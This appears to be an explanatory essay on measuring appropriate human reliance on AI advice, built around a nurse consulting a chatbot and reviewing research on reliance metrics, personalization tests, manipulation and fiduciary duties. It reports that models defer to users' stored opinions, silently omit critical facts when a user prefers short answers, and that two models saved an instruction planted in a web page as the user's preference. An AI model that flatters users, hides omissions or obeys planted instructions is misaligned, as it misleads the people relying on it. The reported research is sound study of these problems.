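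An adviser's record of its user also has more practical value than a companion's. If the nurse moved to another chatbot, she would have to explain her savings, her sleep and her quarrels with her manager again, and she might get worse advice until she had done so. Patients face a similar problem when they change doctors and their notes do not follow them. The prospect of starting again could keep the nurse with a poor adviser after she had begun to doubt it, although she might manage perfectly well without any adviser. Letting her take the record with her would spare her most of that work, but it would not change a habit of asking a chatbot before every decision.

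## How appropriate reliance is defined and measured

A nurse who asks a chatbot before every decision will decide better than she would alone if she follows its good advice and declines its bad advice. To find out whether people do this, researchers need to define appropriate reliance and measure it. They have proposed several definitions, and a person can rely too much by one and too little by another.

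### From autopilots to AI advice

Researchers studied reliance on autopilots and factory controllers long before they studied chatbots. In their review of this work, *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See describe pilots who trusted an autopilot and did not take control even as it crashed their Airbus A320. Similarly, a cruise ship, the Royal Majesty, drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its navigation system had malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. But people can also trust machines too little. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost their potential benefits.

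Lee and See call inappropriate reliance on automation "misuse" and rejection of its capabilities "disuse". Researchers who study AI advice now mostly say "over-reliance" and "under-reliance". Lee and See already treated trust as an attitude that guides reliance without fully determining it.

Besides calibration, they describe two other ways in which trust can fit a machine's abilities. Trust has good resolution if it changes as much as the machine's ability does. If a poor system becomes an excellent one and a user's trust rises only from 70 to 75 out of 100, that trust has poor resolution. Trust is specific if it differs between the machine's functions and between one time and another. The nurse's trust would be specific if she relied on her chatbot for budgets but not for guesses about her manager's motives, and if she became more careful after an update.

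High trust does not always make people less watchful. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53% of its failures, while those who scored low detected 19%.

Lee and See explained inappropriate reliance mainly through examples and did not precisely define appropriate reliance. Some later researchers judged a person's whole pattern of behaviour by its results. If a machine is right 99% of the time and its user 50%, they would consider it appropriate to follow the machine every time. Others judged each decision separately and called reliance appropriate when a person followed correct advice and rejected wrong advice.

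### Two ratios

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, turned the case-by-case approach into a measure that many researchers now use. A participant answers a question, sees the AI's answer, and then answers again. The first answer matters because agreement can look like reliance. If the nurse already thinks that she would keep a pension benefit and the chatbot thinks so too, her final "yes" does not show whether she relied on it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore count only the cases in which the person and the AI disagree, and calculate two ratios from them:

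- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switched to the advice.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person held firm.

Someone who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on both measures. Schemmer and colleagues regard this as a theoretical ideal, because some of an AI's errors are random, with no pattern that could alert anyone. If all its errors were random, people who were less accurate than the AI on average would do best to always follow it, and everyone else would do best never to follow it.

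In a test of the measure, 199 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was normally right about 86% of the time, but the researchers chose reviews it got right only half the time so that participants would see plenty of bad advice. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while the other also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the verdict.

Without highlighting, people switched to correct advice in 30% of the cases where they should have, and kept their own answer despite wrong advice in 72%. Highlighting raised the first figure to 39%, a statistically borderline increase, and left the second almost unchanged at 69%. A count of how often people followed the AI would have shown only that highlighting increased reliance. The two ratios suggest that people mostly followed more of the good advice. People who trusted the AI more switched to correct advice more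 often but kept their own answer despite wrong advice less often.

Schemmer and colleagues did not say how high the ratios must be for reliance to count as appropriate, because this depends on the task. For their own task, they required people with advice to be more accurate than both the people alone and the AI alone. Neither group met this standard. With highlighting, accuracy rose from 53.9% to 56.3%, which could be due to chance. Without it, accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.9%. They therefore measure reliance case by case but judge it by overall results, and one can improve while the other gets worse.

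### A hundred decisions

Suppose the nurse answers 100 yes-or-no questions about employment rules, sees the chatbot's answer to each one, and then gives her final answer. When the chatbot agrees with her, she keeps her answer.

| Her first answer | Chatbot's advice | Questions | What she does | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | Keeps her answer | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | Switches in 24 | 24 |
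| Right | Wrong | 10 | Holds firm in 4 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer | 0 |

Her relative AI reliance is 24/30, or 0.8, and her relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 0.4. She would get 60 questions right alone, and gets 78 right with advice. But the chatbot gets 80 right, so she would do slightly better by copying it every time.

If the trainer gave in every time the chatbot disagreed with her, her score would rise to 80, even though her relative self-reliance would fall from 0.4 to 0. She might not expect this from the two ratios alone, since she abandoned six of the ten correct answers that the chatbot disputed, which suggests that her main problem was giving in too easily. But holding firm kept four answers right and left six others wrong. According to Schemmer and colleagues, a person improves on the AI only if relative self-reliance, multiplied by the number of cases in which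 only the person was right, exceeds the share of right advice she rejected, multiplied by the number of cases in which only the AI was right. For the trainer, the first product is 0.4 × 10 = 4 and the second is 0.2 × 30 = 6. On yes-or-no questions, this means that overruling the AI improves the score only if more than half of the overrulings are correct.

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld distinguish two definitions of appropriate reliance in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). The "outcome-graded" definition judges each case by whether the AI's advice turned out to be right. Under the "strategy-graded" definition, reliance is appropriate if a person defers to the AI when they can expect it to do better than they would. Fok and Weld prefer the strategy-graded definition because judging case by case means blaming people for outcomes they could not have foreseen.

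Judged by the outcome of each case, the nurse over-relied six times and under-relied six times. Always following the chatbot would have produced more over-reliance errors (ten) but also more correct answers, so she under-relied when judged against that policy.

But always following the chatbot may not be her best option, because she can tell good advice from bad to some extent. She sided with the chatbot in 30 of the 40 disagreements. If she had chosen those 30 at random, her expected total would have been 75 correct answers, so her judgement added three. It would have had to add more than five for her to beat always following the chatbot.

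### Reliance and decision quality

How often people follow advice is a poor measure of how well they decide. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an AI that is right on seven of ten yes-or-no decisions and a person who follows it on seven. If she follows it on exactly the seven it gets right, all ten of her decisions are correct. If she overrules it on three that it gets right, only four are correct. If she cannot tell right advice from wrong, her expected accuracy is 58%, below the 70% she would get by following the AI every time.

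People can also reach the same accuracy by relying on an AI in very different ways. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine testing two kinds of explanation on people who start out following half of an AI's recommendations and getting 50% of decisions right. With one kind, people follow only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct. With the other, they follow 90%, and the 10% they reject are all correct recommendations that they should have followed. Accuracy rises to 60% in both cases. A researcher who measured only accuracy would call the explanations equally good, although one made people more selective and the other made them follow nearly everything.

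Their calculations also show that people have less room to improve on an AI as it gets more accurate. If the AI is right 70% of the time, a person has to follow more than 40% of its recommendations to have any chance of beating it. If it is right 90% of the time, she has to follow more than 80%. A user who overruled the 90% adviser on a quarter of yes-or-no questions would do worse than the adviser alone, even if she caught every one of its mistakes.

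### Separating how much people rely from when they rely

To judge whether the nurse should rely more or less on the advice, we need to know how well she could have told good advice from bad. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) builds this into its definition. The framework was a response to a contradiction in published experiments. People with AI advice often did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests under-reliance. Yet researchers who looked at individual cases found that most of the losses came from accepting wrong advice, and blamed over-reliance.

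Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance as the probability that she follows the AI when it disagrees with her own first answer. The nurse's reliance is therefore 30/40, or 75%. They then compare that person with an imaginary rational decision-maker who knows how often she and the AI are each right and must choose between their two answers.

If this decision-maker knows nothing about the individual question, his best strategy is to always follow whichever of them is right more often. His score is the "rational baseline". In the nurse's case it is 80, which he gets by always following the chatbot.

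The decision-maker then sees each question and both answers, and uses any clue they contain. His score is now the "rational benchmark". Suppose the only useful clue is whether a question concerns the nurse's own ward. Of the 40 disagreements, 15 are about her ward, and she is right on nine of these and the chatbot on six. On the other 25, the chatbot is right on 24 and she is right on one. The best policy is to use the nurse's answer on questions about her ward and the chatbot's on everything else. With the 50 questions both got right, this gives 50 + 9 + 24 = 83 correct answers. The difference between the benchmark and the baseline, here three answers, is the most that combining the two sources could add.

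This policy follows the chatbot in 25 of the 40 disagreements, or 62.5%. The nurse followed the chatbot in 75%, so by this definition she over-relied. If the questions had contained no useful clue, the best policy would have been to follow the chatbot every time, and the same 75% would have been under-reliance. Even with the clue, the best policy rejects right advice six times and accepts wrong advice once. A case-by-case measure would count these seven decisions as mistakes even if the nurse had followed that policy.

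The last step splits her loss into two parts. Guo and colleagues ask how well the rational decision-maker would do if he had to follow the chatbot exactly as often as she did. He would follow it on all 25 questions that don't concern the ward and on five that do. He could expect to get two of those five right, plus six of the ten ward questions on which he kept her answer. His total would be 50 + 24 + 2 + 6, or 82.

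| Policy | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Always following the chatbot (rational baseline) | 80 |
| Best use of the clue (rational benchmark) | 83 |
| Best use of the clue while following the chatbot in 75% of disagreements | 82 |
| What the nurse did | 78 |

She scores five answers below the benchmark. She loses one of these by following the chatbot too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and the other four by following it on the wrong questions, which they call discrimination loss. They divide each loss by the possible gain of three answers, so her reliance loss is 1/3 and her discrimination loss is 4/3. The total exceeds 1 because she did worse than the baseline. Telling her to be more sceptical in general would recover one answer at most. She would gain much more from learning which questions the chatbot tends to get wrong, which Lee and See would describe as making her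 trust more specific.

The framework can also give some mistakes more weight than others, because it measures losses in the decision-maker's payoff. A wrong belief about a notice period, which might cost the nurse a month's pay, would count for more than one about the dress code, which would cost her nothing. If she and the chatbot were both guessing, every level of reliance would do equally well, so none could sensibly be called excessive.

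Payoffs can also change what experimental results mean. In the paperclip task that Akbulut and colleagues used to measure over-reliance, participants expected ten cents for each plausible use they listed, up to twenty uses, and another two dollars if all twenty were plausible. The researchers also told them they could copy any number of suggestions without penalty. Someone who had run out of better ideas therefore lost nothing by copying a doubtful suggestion, and some of what the study counted as over-reliance may have been a sensible gamble.

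### A reanalysis of law school questions

Guo and colleagues applied their framework to an experiment by Bansal and co-authors, in which people answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test, with help from an AI. Bansal's team had made the AI about as accurate as the participants, so that neither was obviously better to follow. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation, and others also saw one of three kinds of explanation.

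Bansal and co-authors found that people helped by the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Explanations didn't improve performance further. They raised accuracy when the AI was right but lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the researchers suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI.

The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than the rational decision-maker would have. They achieved only a small part of the possible improvement, and nearly all of their loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions rather than from following it too often. Reducing their general trust in the AI would therefore have helped little. Guo and colleagues suggest designing explanations to help people tell when the AI is likely to be right, instead of describing only how it reaches its answers.

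The size of the discrimination loss depends on how much the rational decision-maker is assumed to know. The LSAT questions were all different, and in their main calculation of the benchmark, Guo and colleagues in effect assume that he knows the correct answer to each one. No real participant could know this, so the calculation exaggerates how much people lost by choosing badly. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a more cautious calculation that groups similar questions together.

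The framework can also reveal that an experiment was unable to test what it was meant to test. In Lai and Tan's study of hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the rational decision-maker gained almost nothing from their answers. People could hardly have improved on the AI, whatever explanations they saw.

The framework allows only two choices, the person's answer or the AI's, which seriously limits its use for personal advice. If the nurse was inclined to stay, the chatbot advised her to resign, and she asked for shorter hours instead, we could not use the framework to determine whether she had relied on the chatbot.

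### What current measures leave out

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through people's behaviour, and found little agreement on how to measure it. Ten used what they call the traditional view, which counts all following of wrong advice as over-reliance and all rejection of right advice as under-reliance, even if the person had the same answer in mind from the start. Another ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The remaining two assessed whether the AI's influence had helped or harmed the person's decision.

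The nurse's 100 answers show how much this choice matters:

| Measure | Traditional view | Schemmer's approach |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 16 of 20 cases (80%) | 6 of 10 cases (60%) |
| Under-reliance | 6 of 80 cases (7.5%) | 6 of 30 cases (20%) |

Schemmer's approach has the advantage of not attributing to the chatbot ten mistakes that the nurse would have made anyway. But as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, researchers cannot infer reliance when the advice matches a person's first decision. The measure therefore misses any harm a flattering adviser does by agreeing with a decision the nurse has already half made. To detect that harm, researchers would have to compare how often people who received advice changed their minds with how often a similar group without advice did.

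Asking for a first answer can also change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. Twenty of the 22 experiments used this design at least once. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people who have committed to an answer may stick to it, which could explain why their participants rarely switched to correct advice. Guo and colleagues found a similar effect when they reanalysed an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be arrested again. People who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's relied on the AI closer to the ideal amount, but were slightly worse at choosing when to rely on it. The nurse rarely writes down her own view before she asks the chatbot, and after eight months of conversations, even her first answer may be influenced by what it has told her before.

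Most of the experiments differed from ordinary advice in other ways. The tasks were mostly classifications with a known correct answer, and people could only accept or reject the AI's verdict. Twenty recruited novices, often for tasks unrelated to anything they knew, and seven used a simulated AI. A separate review, *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?* (Raees, Khan and colleagues, 2026), also concluded that researchers have largely neglected to recreate realistic decisions. Someone who spots few errors in an AI's judgement of strangers' hotel reviews might spot many more in its advice about her own ward. But she might also want a particular answer about her own life, and participants seldom have such a preference about a hotel.

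Another weakness, according to Raees and Papangelis, is that researchers usually measure reliance separately for each interaction and seldom follow it as people gain experience or as the system changes. Researchers also rarely measure whether people lose skills. The nurse could score well on both ratios this month and badly next year, either because an update made the chatbot worse or because she stopped practising the judgement that let her catch its mistakes.

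Researchers have also paid more attention to over-reliance than to under-reliance. Of the 22 experiments, 13 reported a measure called over-reliance and eight reported one called under-reliance. Measuring only over-reliance can make a harmful remedy look successful. If the nurse ignored the chatbot completely, her over-reliance would fall to zero, but she would get 60 answers right instead of 78. Microsoft researchers warn in *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues, 2025) that measures against over-reliance can backfire, and recommend testing them on users. Such tests need to count the good advice that people reject as well as the bad advice they accept.

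### Long answers and long conversations

The usual measures fit chatbots particularly badly. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers developed them for systems that give one short verdict. The simplest measure is how often a person's final answer agrees with the AI's. Another is how often the person switches to the AI's answer. A third, the "weight of advice", is used for numerical answers and measures how far the person moves towards the AI's estimate. If the nurse thinks her savings will last six months, the chatbot estimates four and she settles on five, she has moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5.

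None of these works well when the advice is a page of text. Suppose the chatbot estimates how long the nurse's savings would last, explains a pension rule, guesses at her manager's motives and recommends that she resign. She accepts the estimate and the rule, doubts the guess and decides to stay. Judged by her final decision, she did not rely on the chatbot, but judged by the number of its claims she accepted, she relied on it for half of them. The chatbot may also have influenced her earlier, if it was the first to describe her problem as a choice between staying and resigning.

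Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues propose measuring reliance on each part of an answer separately and tracking that reliance from one message to the next. When people write with an AI's help, researchers could compare the AI's text with the final version. They could also record whether users open the sources behind an answer or ask follow-up questions. People who rely heavily on an adviser and rarely check its answers may be over-relying, even when those answers happen to be right.

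*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) gives a further reason to watch what people do during a conversation. Someone who accepts an answer after thinking it through gets the same result as someone who accepts it blindly, so measures based only on results cannot distinguish them. The difference would matter once the advice got worse. But checking is an imperfect sign of good judgement. A user with strong evidence that an adviser handles budgets well may be right to stop checking its sums, while another user may open every source without understanding any of them.

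For questions with no agreed correct answer, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues suggest judging reliance by what happens to the user. They would call her reliance on the AI appropriate if she achieved what she wanted, and over-reliance if she did not. This has the same problem that Fok and Weld saw in grading people by outcomes. If the nurse followed careful advice to move to another ward, and the excellent manager there left a week later, she would count as having over-relied. If she followed reckless advice to resign without savings and happened to find a better job the next day, her reliance would count as appropriate.

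## Tests for advice that has no known right answer

If the nurse resigns, she will never learn how the next year on the ward would have gone. Jacovi and colleagues' experiment, in which researchers make an adviser better or worse and check whether trust changes to match, does not help here either, because the researchers have to know which version gives better advice. But even without a correct answer, we can use five tests to check how a chatbot arrived at its advice and how the advice affected her.

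| Test | Procedure | Use on AI systems so far |
|---|---|---|
| Changed facts | Alter stored facts that should not matter and see whether the advice changes | Several large tests, with invented users |
| Disclosure | Tell the user how the adviser tailored its advice and ask whether she still endorses it | A small experiment with a chatbot that secretly measured heart rate; larger ones only on political advertisements |
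| Removal | Take the adviser away and see what the user can still do | Experiments on fractions and reading, but not on personal decisions |
| Independent source | Put the question to someone who has not seen the advice | Comparisons of chatbots' advice with people's |
| Reversed interests | Ask whether the advice would differ if the provider gained from the opposite choice | Tests of sponsored product recommendations; for personal advice, only a proposal |

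### What people ask

In their study of donated messages, Cheng and colleagues give "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" as an example of a request for a verdict, rather than a question about what might make the criticism fair or unfair. In two public collections of chatbot conversations, users asked the chatbot for the interpretation or judgement in more than 90% of personal questions about understanding people or judging their conduct. They asked for a decision in about 45% of questions about what to do. So the nurse may have asked for a verdict on her manager long before she asked about resigning, and that verdict may now be in her file.

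People do not know their own AI habits well. Only 12 of the 52 people who donated their messages correctly named the type of request they made most often. After seeing an analysis of their messages, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, and 19 planned to ask for fewer verdicts. But the wording of a request cannot show whether someone relies on AI too much, because a person who types "Should I take a career risk by quitting my job?" may ignore the answer.

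Suppose the nurse's file contains a note from March: "Manager humiliated her in front of colleagues over a late chart." The file also records her savings, poor sleep and preference for short answers. She asks the chatbot whether to resign, and it tells her to.

### Changing what the file contains

In the changed-facts test, a tester asks the chatbot the same question many times with each of two versions of the file that differ in one respect, such as whether a note says "humiliated" or "criticised". A single changed answer shows little, because chatbots often answer the same question differently. If the chatbot recommended resigning in 14 of 20 attempts with one version and 6 of 20 with the other, the difference would probably not be due to chance. If changing "humiliated" to "criticised" made the chatbot recommend staying, its advice would depend heavily on how the note described a single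 event.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a large test of this kind, covering 18 models, the newest from late 2025. It pairs each of 500 questions with roughly ten stored facts about an invented user. In 200 cases, the facts include a strong opinion that should not influence the answer. For example, a lead software engineer who considers daily meetings "micromanagement theater" asks what to put in a proposal for an engineering team's daily workflow. Another 200 cases include facts from an unrelated part of the user's life. In the remaining 100, a good answer requires the stored facts.

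An AI judge rated the answers, and a case counted as a failure if any of its three answers failed. By this measure, the median model deferred to the user's stored opinion in 97.8% of cases and brought in unrelated facts in 53%. Counting only the first answer lowers the medians to about 87% and 28%. The best model, GPT-5.2, deferred to the user's opinion in 59% of cases, or 36% counting only the first answer.

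Two checks suggest that the stored facts caused most of this deference. When the researchers gave models another user's facts instead, failure rates fell from 59–100% to 6–42%. When they removed the facts, about 30% of cases still failed, perhaps because models tend to be agreeable anyway. The judge was still given the user's opinion, so it may also have counted coincidental agreement as deference. The results were similar when the question came at the end of a longer conversation.

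These rates do not show how often chatbots defer to users in everyday use, because Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find combinations of facts and questions that made models fail, and kept the most effective ones. In roughly one case in five, the judge also disagreed with a human rater about whether an answer had failed.

A stored fact can also affect what an adviser leaves out. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested five models on 100 everyday decisions and changed only what the file recorded about the user. Adding "Prefers short, simple answers" raised the share of answers that omitted something critical from 4–16%, depending on the model, to 12–64%. Most of these answers gave no sign that anything was missing. In 20 cases, the best choice depended on the user's values, such as which type of life insurance to buy. In these cases, models rarely picked an option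 without explaining the trade-off when the line was absent, but did so in 3–38% of answers when it was present.

The nurse's chatbot might therefore tell her to resign without mentioning her notice period, because she once said she liked short answers. If it would have recommended resigning anyway, a tester who compared only the recommendations would miss the omission. The saved preference might not even have come from her. When Cahyono had the models summarise a web page containing an instruction to AI assistants, two of them always saved the instruction as the user's own preference.

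### Kinder answers that question the problem

Knowing more about a user does not always make a chatbot agree with her more. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, had nine models answer 250 personal questions adapted from Reddit, with and without a randomly generated profile of the user. The profiles included age, education, employment and personality. An AI judge compared the two answers, so 50% in the table means the profile made no difference.

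| Type of question | Quality compared | Share of pairs in which the answer with a profile showed more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | Emotional validation | 65.8% |
| Personal advice | Hedging and deference | 70.0% |
| Personal advice | Acceptance of the user's framing | 26.8% |
| Who was at fault | Acceptance of the user's framing | 50.9% |
| Debate | Openness to the user's position | 70.4% |

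When given a user's profile, the models gave gentler advice but were more likely to question how the user had described the problem. For example, a chatbot might suggest that the nurse needs sleep more urgently than a new job. In debates, profiles made models more open to the user's view, while a neutral text had no such effect in the one model the researchers checked.

In longer exchanges, one model abandoned its position more often when a simulated user argued from personal experience, but not when it had only the profile. It also became more likely to support what the user wanted at that moment over her long-term goal. The nurse's nightly stories about her manager could have a similar effect.

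Kelley and Riedl treat questioning the user's framing as a sign of independence, but a chatbot can also question it because of a stereotype. If a profile describes the nurse as emotionally unstable, the chatbot might doubt that her manager is the problem. The comparison measured tone and framing, not whether the advice was better or even whether the recommendation changed.

### Which facts should matter

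Someone must decide which facts are irrelevant before running the changed-facts test, and people can reasonably disagree about that. Pulipaka and colleagues count it as a failure when a user asks for deep-sea documentaries and the chatbot warns her about her fear of deep water, but some users might want the warning. The engineer's dislike of daily meetings should probably not determine how another team works, but it may be relevant if the engineer has to lead that team.

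A fact about a user can also be relevant to one part of a task but not another. *MemAdapter* (Ning, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who is a cardiologist. An AI system can reasonably explain a treatment to this user in technical terms, but it should not recommend the treatment the user prefers when the patient's results favour another. In the paper's tests on questions with known answers, adding accurate and relevant memories lowered accuracy from 96.0% to 77.3%.

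The nurse's complaint should not affect the chatbot's estimate of how long her savings will last or of her chances of finding another job. It should affect the estimate of how unhappy she would be if she stayed, but only as much as one person's account of one incident justifies. A tester could remove the complaint and compare the new answer with the original part by part. If her job prospects looked worse without the complaint, it had influenced an estimate it should not have. If only the final recommendation changed, the tester could not say whether the complaint had influenced it too much, because that depends partly on how much the nurse values respect at work.

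Other facts in her file are just as hard to classify. Poor sleep may be a reason to leave the ward, but also a reason not to make a big decision this week. Her age affects her pension, but it could also lead a chatbot to assume she is too old to retrain.

An adviser that ignored the file would pass this test, but its advice might not fit her life. Pulipaka and colleagues found the same tradeoff when they let models see only the memories that closely matched the question. Under the strictest filter, deference to stored opinions fell from 88% to 14% of cases, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%.

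### Telling the user how the adviser tailored its advice

In the disclosure test, the provider would tell the nurse which facts the chatbot used, which it left out and what instructions it followed. She might learn that it had opened with the March incident and left out a January message in which she called the ward her second family. She would then say whether she still accepted the advice. The provider should ask before she resigns, because afterwards she would have a strong motive to defend her decision.

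This test follows from the view that manipulation is hidden influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define online manipulation as covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide (*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, 2019). They consider the loss of autonomy a deeper harm than any loss of money. Their examples in *Online Manipulation* (2019) include advertising aimed at vulnerable teenagers. On their account, if the nurse knows how the chatbot influenced her and still endorses the advice, it has not manipulated her.

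Critics reply that people can manipulate each other openly. A man may mention his late mother to his sister because he knows it makes her give in, even though she knows what he is doing. One alternative account defines manipulation as careless influence, in which the influencer wants to succeed but does not care whether they give the other person good reasons. By that standard, a chatbot designed to bring up whatever changes the nurse's mind would be manipulating her even if it disclosed every fact it used. To apply this account, a tester would need to know how the provider had trained the chatbot to choose those facts.

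Disclosure may also have little effect on people's decisions. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) showed people political advertisements, some tailored to their personality. Across three studies, the tailored advertisements were more persuasive, and a pop-up warning made no meaningful difference. In Wei and colleagues' experiment with hidden heart-rate sensing, people rated the chatbot as less persuasive after learning about the sensing, but their opinions moved towards its position about as much as before. However, the disclosure always came halfway through the session.

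So the nurse could say that she had discounted the March incident and still be influenced by it. A better test would give the disclosure to only some users and compare the two groups' decisions as well as their statements. The disclosure should also be more specific than a pop-up. In other research, advertisements became less effective when people learned that the ads used information collected elsewhere or inferred without their input.

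Good advice can fail the test if the disclosure is unsettling. Suppose the chatbot suggested that the nurse wait until after the weekend to decide because she was writing at three in the morning. She might reject this sensible suggestion because she disliked being watched. Disclosures can also be wrong, since a chatbot's account of why it gave some advice may not match what influenced it. The changed-facts test can help detect this. If the chatbot says it relied on her savings but gives the same advice when her savings are ten times larger, its explanation is doubtful.

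### Taking the adviser away

In the experiments on fractions and reading, researchers could take the AI away and count correct answers. The nurse's decision can't be scored this way, but a tester could check whether she can still reason about it without the chatbot. A few days after she got the advice, the tester could ask her for the best argument for staying, what would change her mind, and what she would do if her manager announced that he was leaving. If she remembered only the verdict, she would struggle to adapt it. The tester should compare her answers with ones she gave before consulting the chatbot, because she may have found these questions just as hard then.

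If she does well, she has understood the decision and can revise it herself. But she can also do well after bad advice, because a flattering chatbot may supply five fluent reasons for leaving that she can repeat. Asking her for the case against the advice makes this less likely. Good advice can fail the test if it depends on something she couldn't reasonably be expected to work out, such as a complicated pension rule.

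Some chatbots may do more than others to help people think for themselves, but challenging users is not enough to achieve this. Cheng and colleagues analysed messages from the three-week experiment and found that users asked for verdicts in 5.4% of messages with the flattering chatbot, 5.5% with the challenging one and 4.4% with the neutral one.

They also trained four small models to give fewer verdicts and more help with thinking. People choosing the answer they preferred picked the retrained models' answers 46% of the time. A separate group, choosing the answer that would better help them develop their own interpretation, picked those answers 53% of the time, which is not clearly different from an even split. The researchers did not test whether such answers left people better able to decide on their own.

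### Asking someone else

The nurse could ask a careers adviser, an online forum or a colleague from her ward without revealing what the chatbot recommended. Agreement would suggest that the recommendation was not just a quirk of the chatbot. But some sources recommend leaving far more readily than others.

*Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compares relationship advice from chatbots with advice from a Reddit community. On posts where the community agreed most strongly, the top comments overwhelmingly favoured leaving, while the chatbots validated people's feelings and avoided telling them what to do. This difference does not show which advice was better, and the paper treats the community's directness as a local norm. If a forum's commenters tell nine in ten people to leave whatever their story, their advice gives the nurse little information about her own situation. She could check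 what they tell people whose managers sound reasonable.

Two sources can also give similar advice for different reasons. The AI in the donation experiment adapted to what its users had in mind, but Maier and colleagues suggest that the human advisers thought like the people they advised because they came from the same population. A fellow nurse might agree with her about resigning because they share a grievance, while the chatbot might agree because she sounded determined to go. She would learn more from someone who did not know which option she preferred.

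The nurse may also ask a person a different question from the one she asks a chatbot. Cheng and colleagues had 520 people discuss a decision with a partner labelled as either an AI or a human, although both were AI systems. People asked for verdicts in 20.0% of messages to the supposed AI and 11.1% of messages to the supposed human. The label may not explain the whole gap, because the two partners also behaved differently. For a fair comparison, the nurse could write her question down once and give the same text to the person and the chatbot.

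Good advice can fail this test because the chatbot has more information about the nurse than other advisers do. A careers adviser who has heard only a ten-minute summary may recommend staying because the nurse forgot to mention how badly she sleeps. When advisers disagree, she should ask which facts each of them relied on.

### Reversing the provider's interests

Suppose recruitment agencies pay the chatbot's provider for each nurse who applies for a job through them. The reversed-interests test is whether the chatbot would still tell the nurse to resign if hospitals instead paid the provider to keep their staff. A tester could describe one arrangement or the other in a model's instructions, give it the same file and question many times under each, and compare the answers.

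In the course example, the adviser on commission recommended the course to 60 of every 100 lenient users, and the course suited 30 of them. If the adviser earned money only when people did not buy, it would recommend the course to nobody. All 60 recommendations would then fail the test, including the 30 good ones. Removing the commission would change only the 30 bad ones, assuming the adviser would then be honest. So when judging a particular piece of advice, it is better to remove the provider's interest than to reverse it. Reversing it could still make a small bias easier to detect.

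The closest experiments compare product recommendations with and without a sponsor, as *Just Ask for a Table* did with twelve models. The nurse could hardly make this comparison by reading her chatbot's answers. Meguellati and colleagues cite a study in which people often failed to notice personalised advertisements in a chatbot's replies unless someone disclosed them, and disclosure reduced their trust.

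Bad advice can pass this test if the provider's interests influenced the chatbot's training. For example, a chatbot trained on users' ratings may side with the nurse against her manager under either set of instructions. To detect this, testers would have to compare models trained for different goals, which usually requires the provider's cooperation.

### Bad advice that passes and good advice that fails

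Suppose a chatbot tells everyone who asks about resigning to stay until they have another job. It ignores their files, so changing a stored fact makes no difference and there is no tailoring to disclose. Users can easily remember the rule and apply it themselves, most of their friends would agree with it, and the provider gains nothing from it. This advice passes all five tests and suits many people, but it could harm a nurse whose manager is making her ill.

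Advice to leave at once might be right for her and still fail every test. The advice might change when the tester removes the complaint, and she might dislike learning how the chatbot used her file. She might be unable to explain the pension rule behind it without the chatbot's help. Her sister might disagree, and the provider might earn a fee from her next employer.

The number of tests a piece of advice passes is therefore a poor measure of its quality. A failed test is more useful as a sign of what to check next. If removing the complaint changes the recommendation, the nurse should find out whether the complaint is fair, perhaps by asking a colleague who saw the incident. If the provider would profit from her leaving, she could ask someone with no financial interest in her decision whether she should wait.

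## What a loyal adviser would owe its user

The nurse could hardly test whether the provider's interests affect her chatbot's advice. Similarly, a patient cannot tell whether a surgeon who recommends an operation would still recommend it if he earned nothing from it. The law places duties on the surgeon so that she doesn't have to find out herself, and courts and professional bodies enforce those duties.

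### The duties of doctors and lawyers

A fiduciary is someone who must act in another person's interests because that person has to trust them. Fiduciaries such as doctors and lawyers must put the client's interests ahead of their own (loyalty), do the work competently (care), and keep the client's information private (confidentiality). If the company providing the nurse's chatbot owed her the same duties, it would breach loyalty by having the chatbot recommend a retraining course to earn a commission. It would breach care by carelessly releasing a model that got her savings wrong, and confidentiality by telling her manager what she had said about him.

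A fiduciary can be disloyal without harming anyone. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, give the example of a lawyer who trades shares using information from a client, which breaches his duty even if the client loses nothing. Such a rule suits advice on questions with no known right answer. The nurse would have to prove only that the provider had put its own interests ahead of hers when advising her, not that resigning was a mistake.

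### Companies that hold personal data

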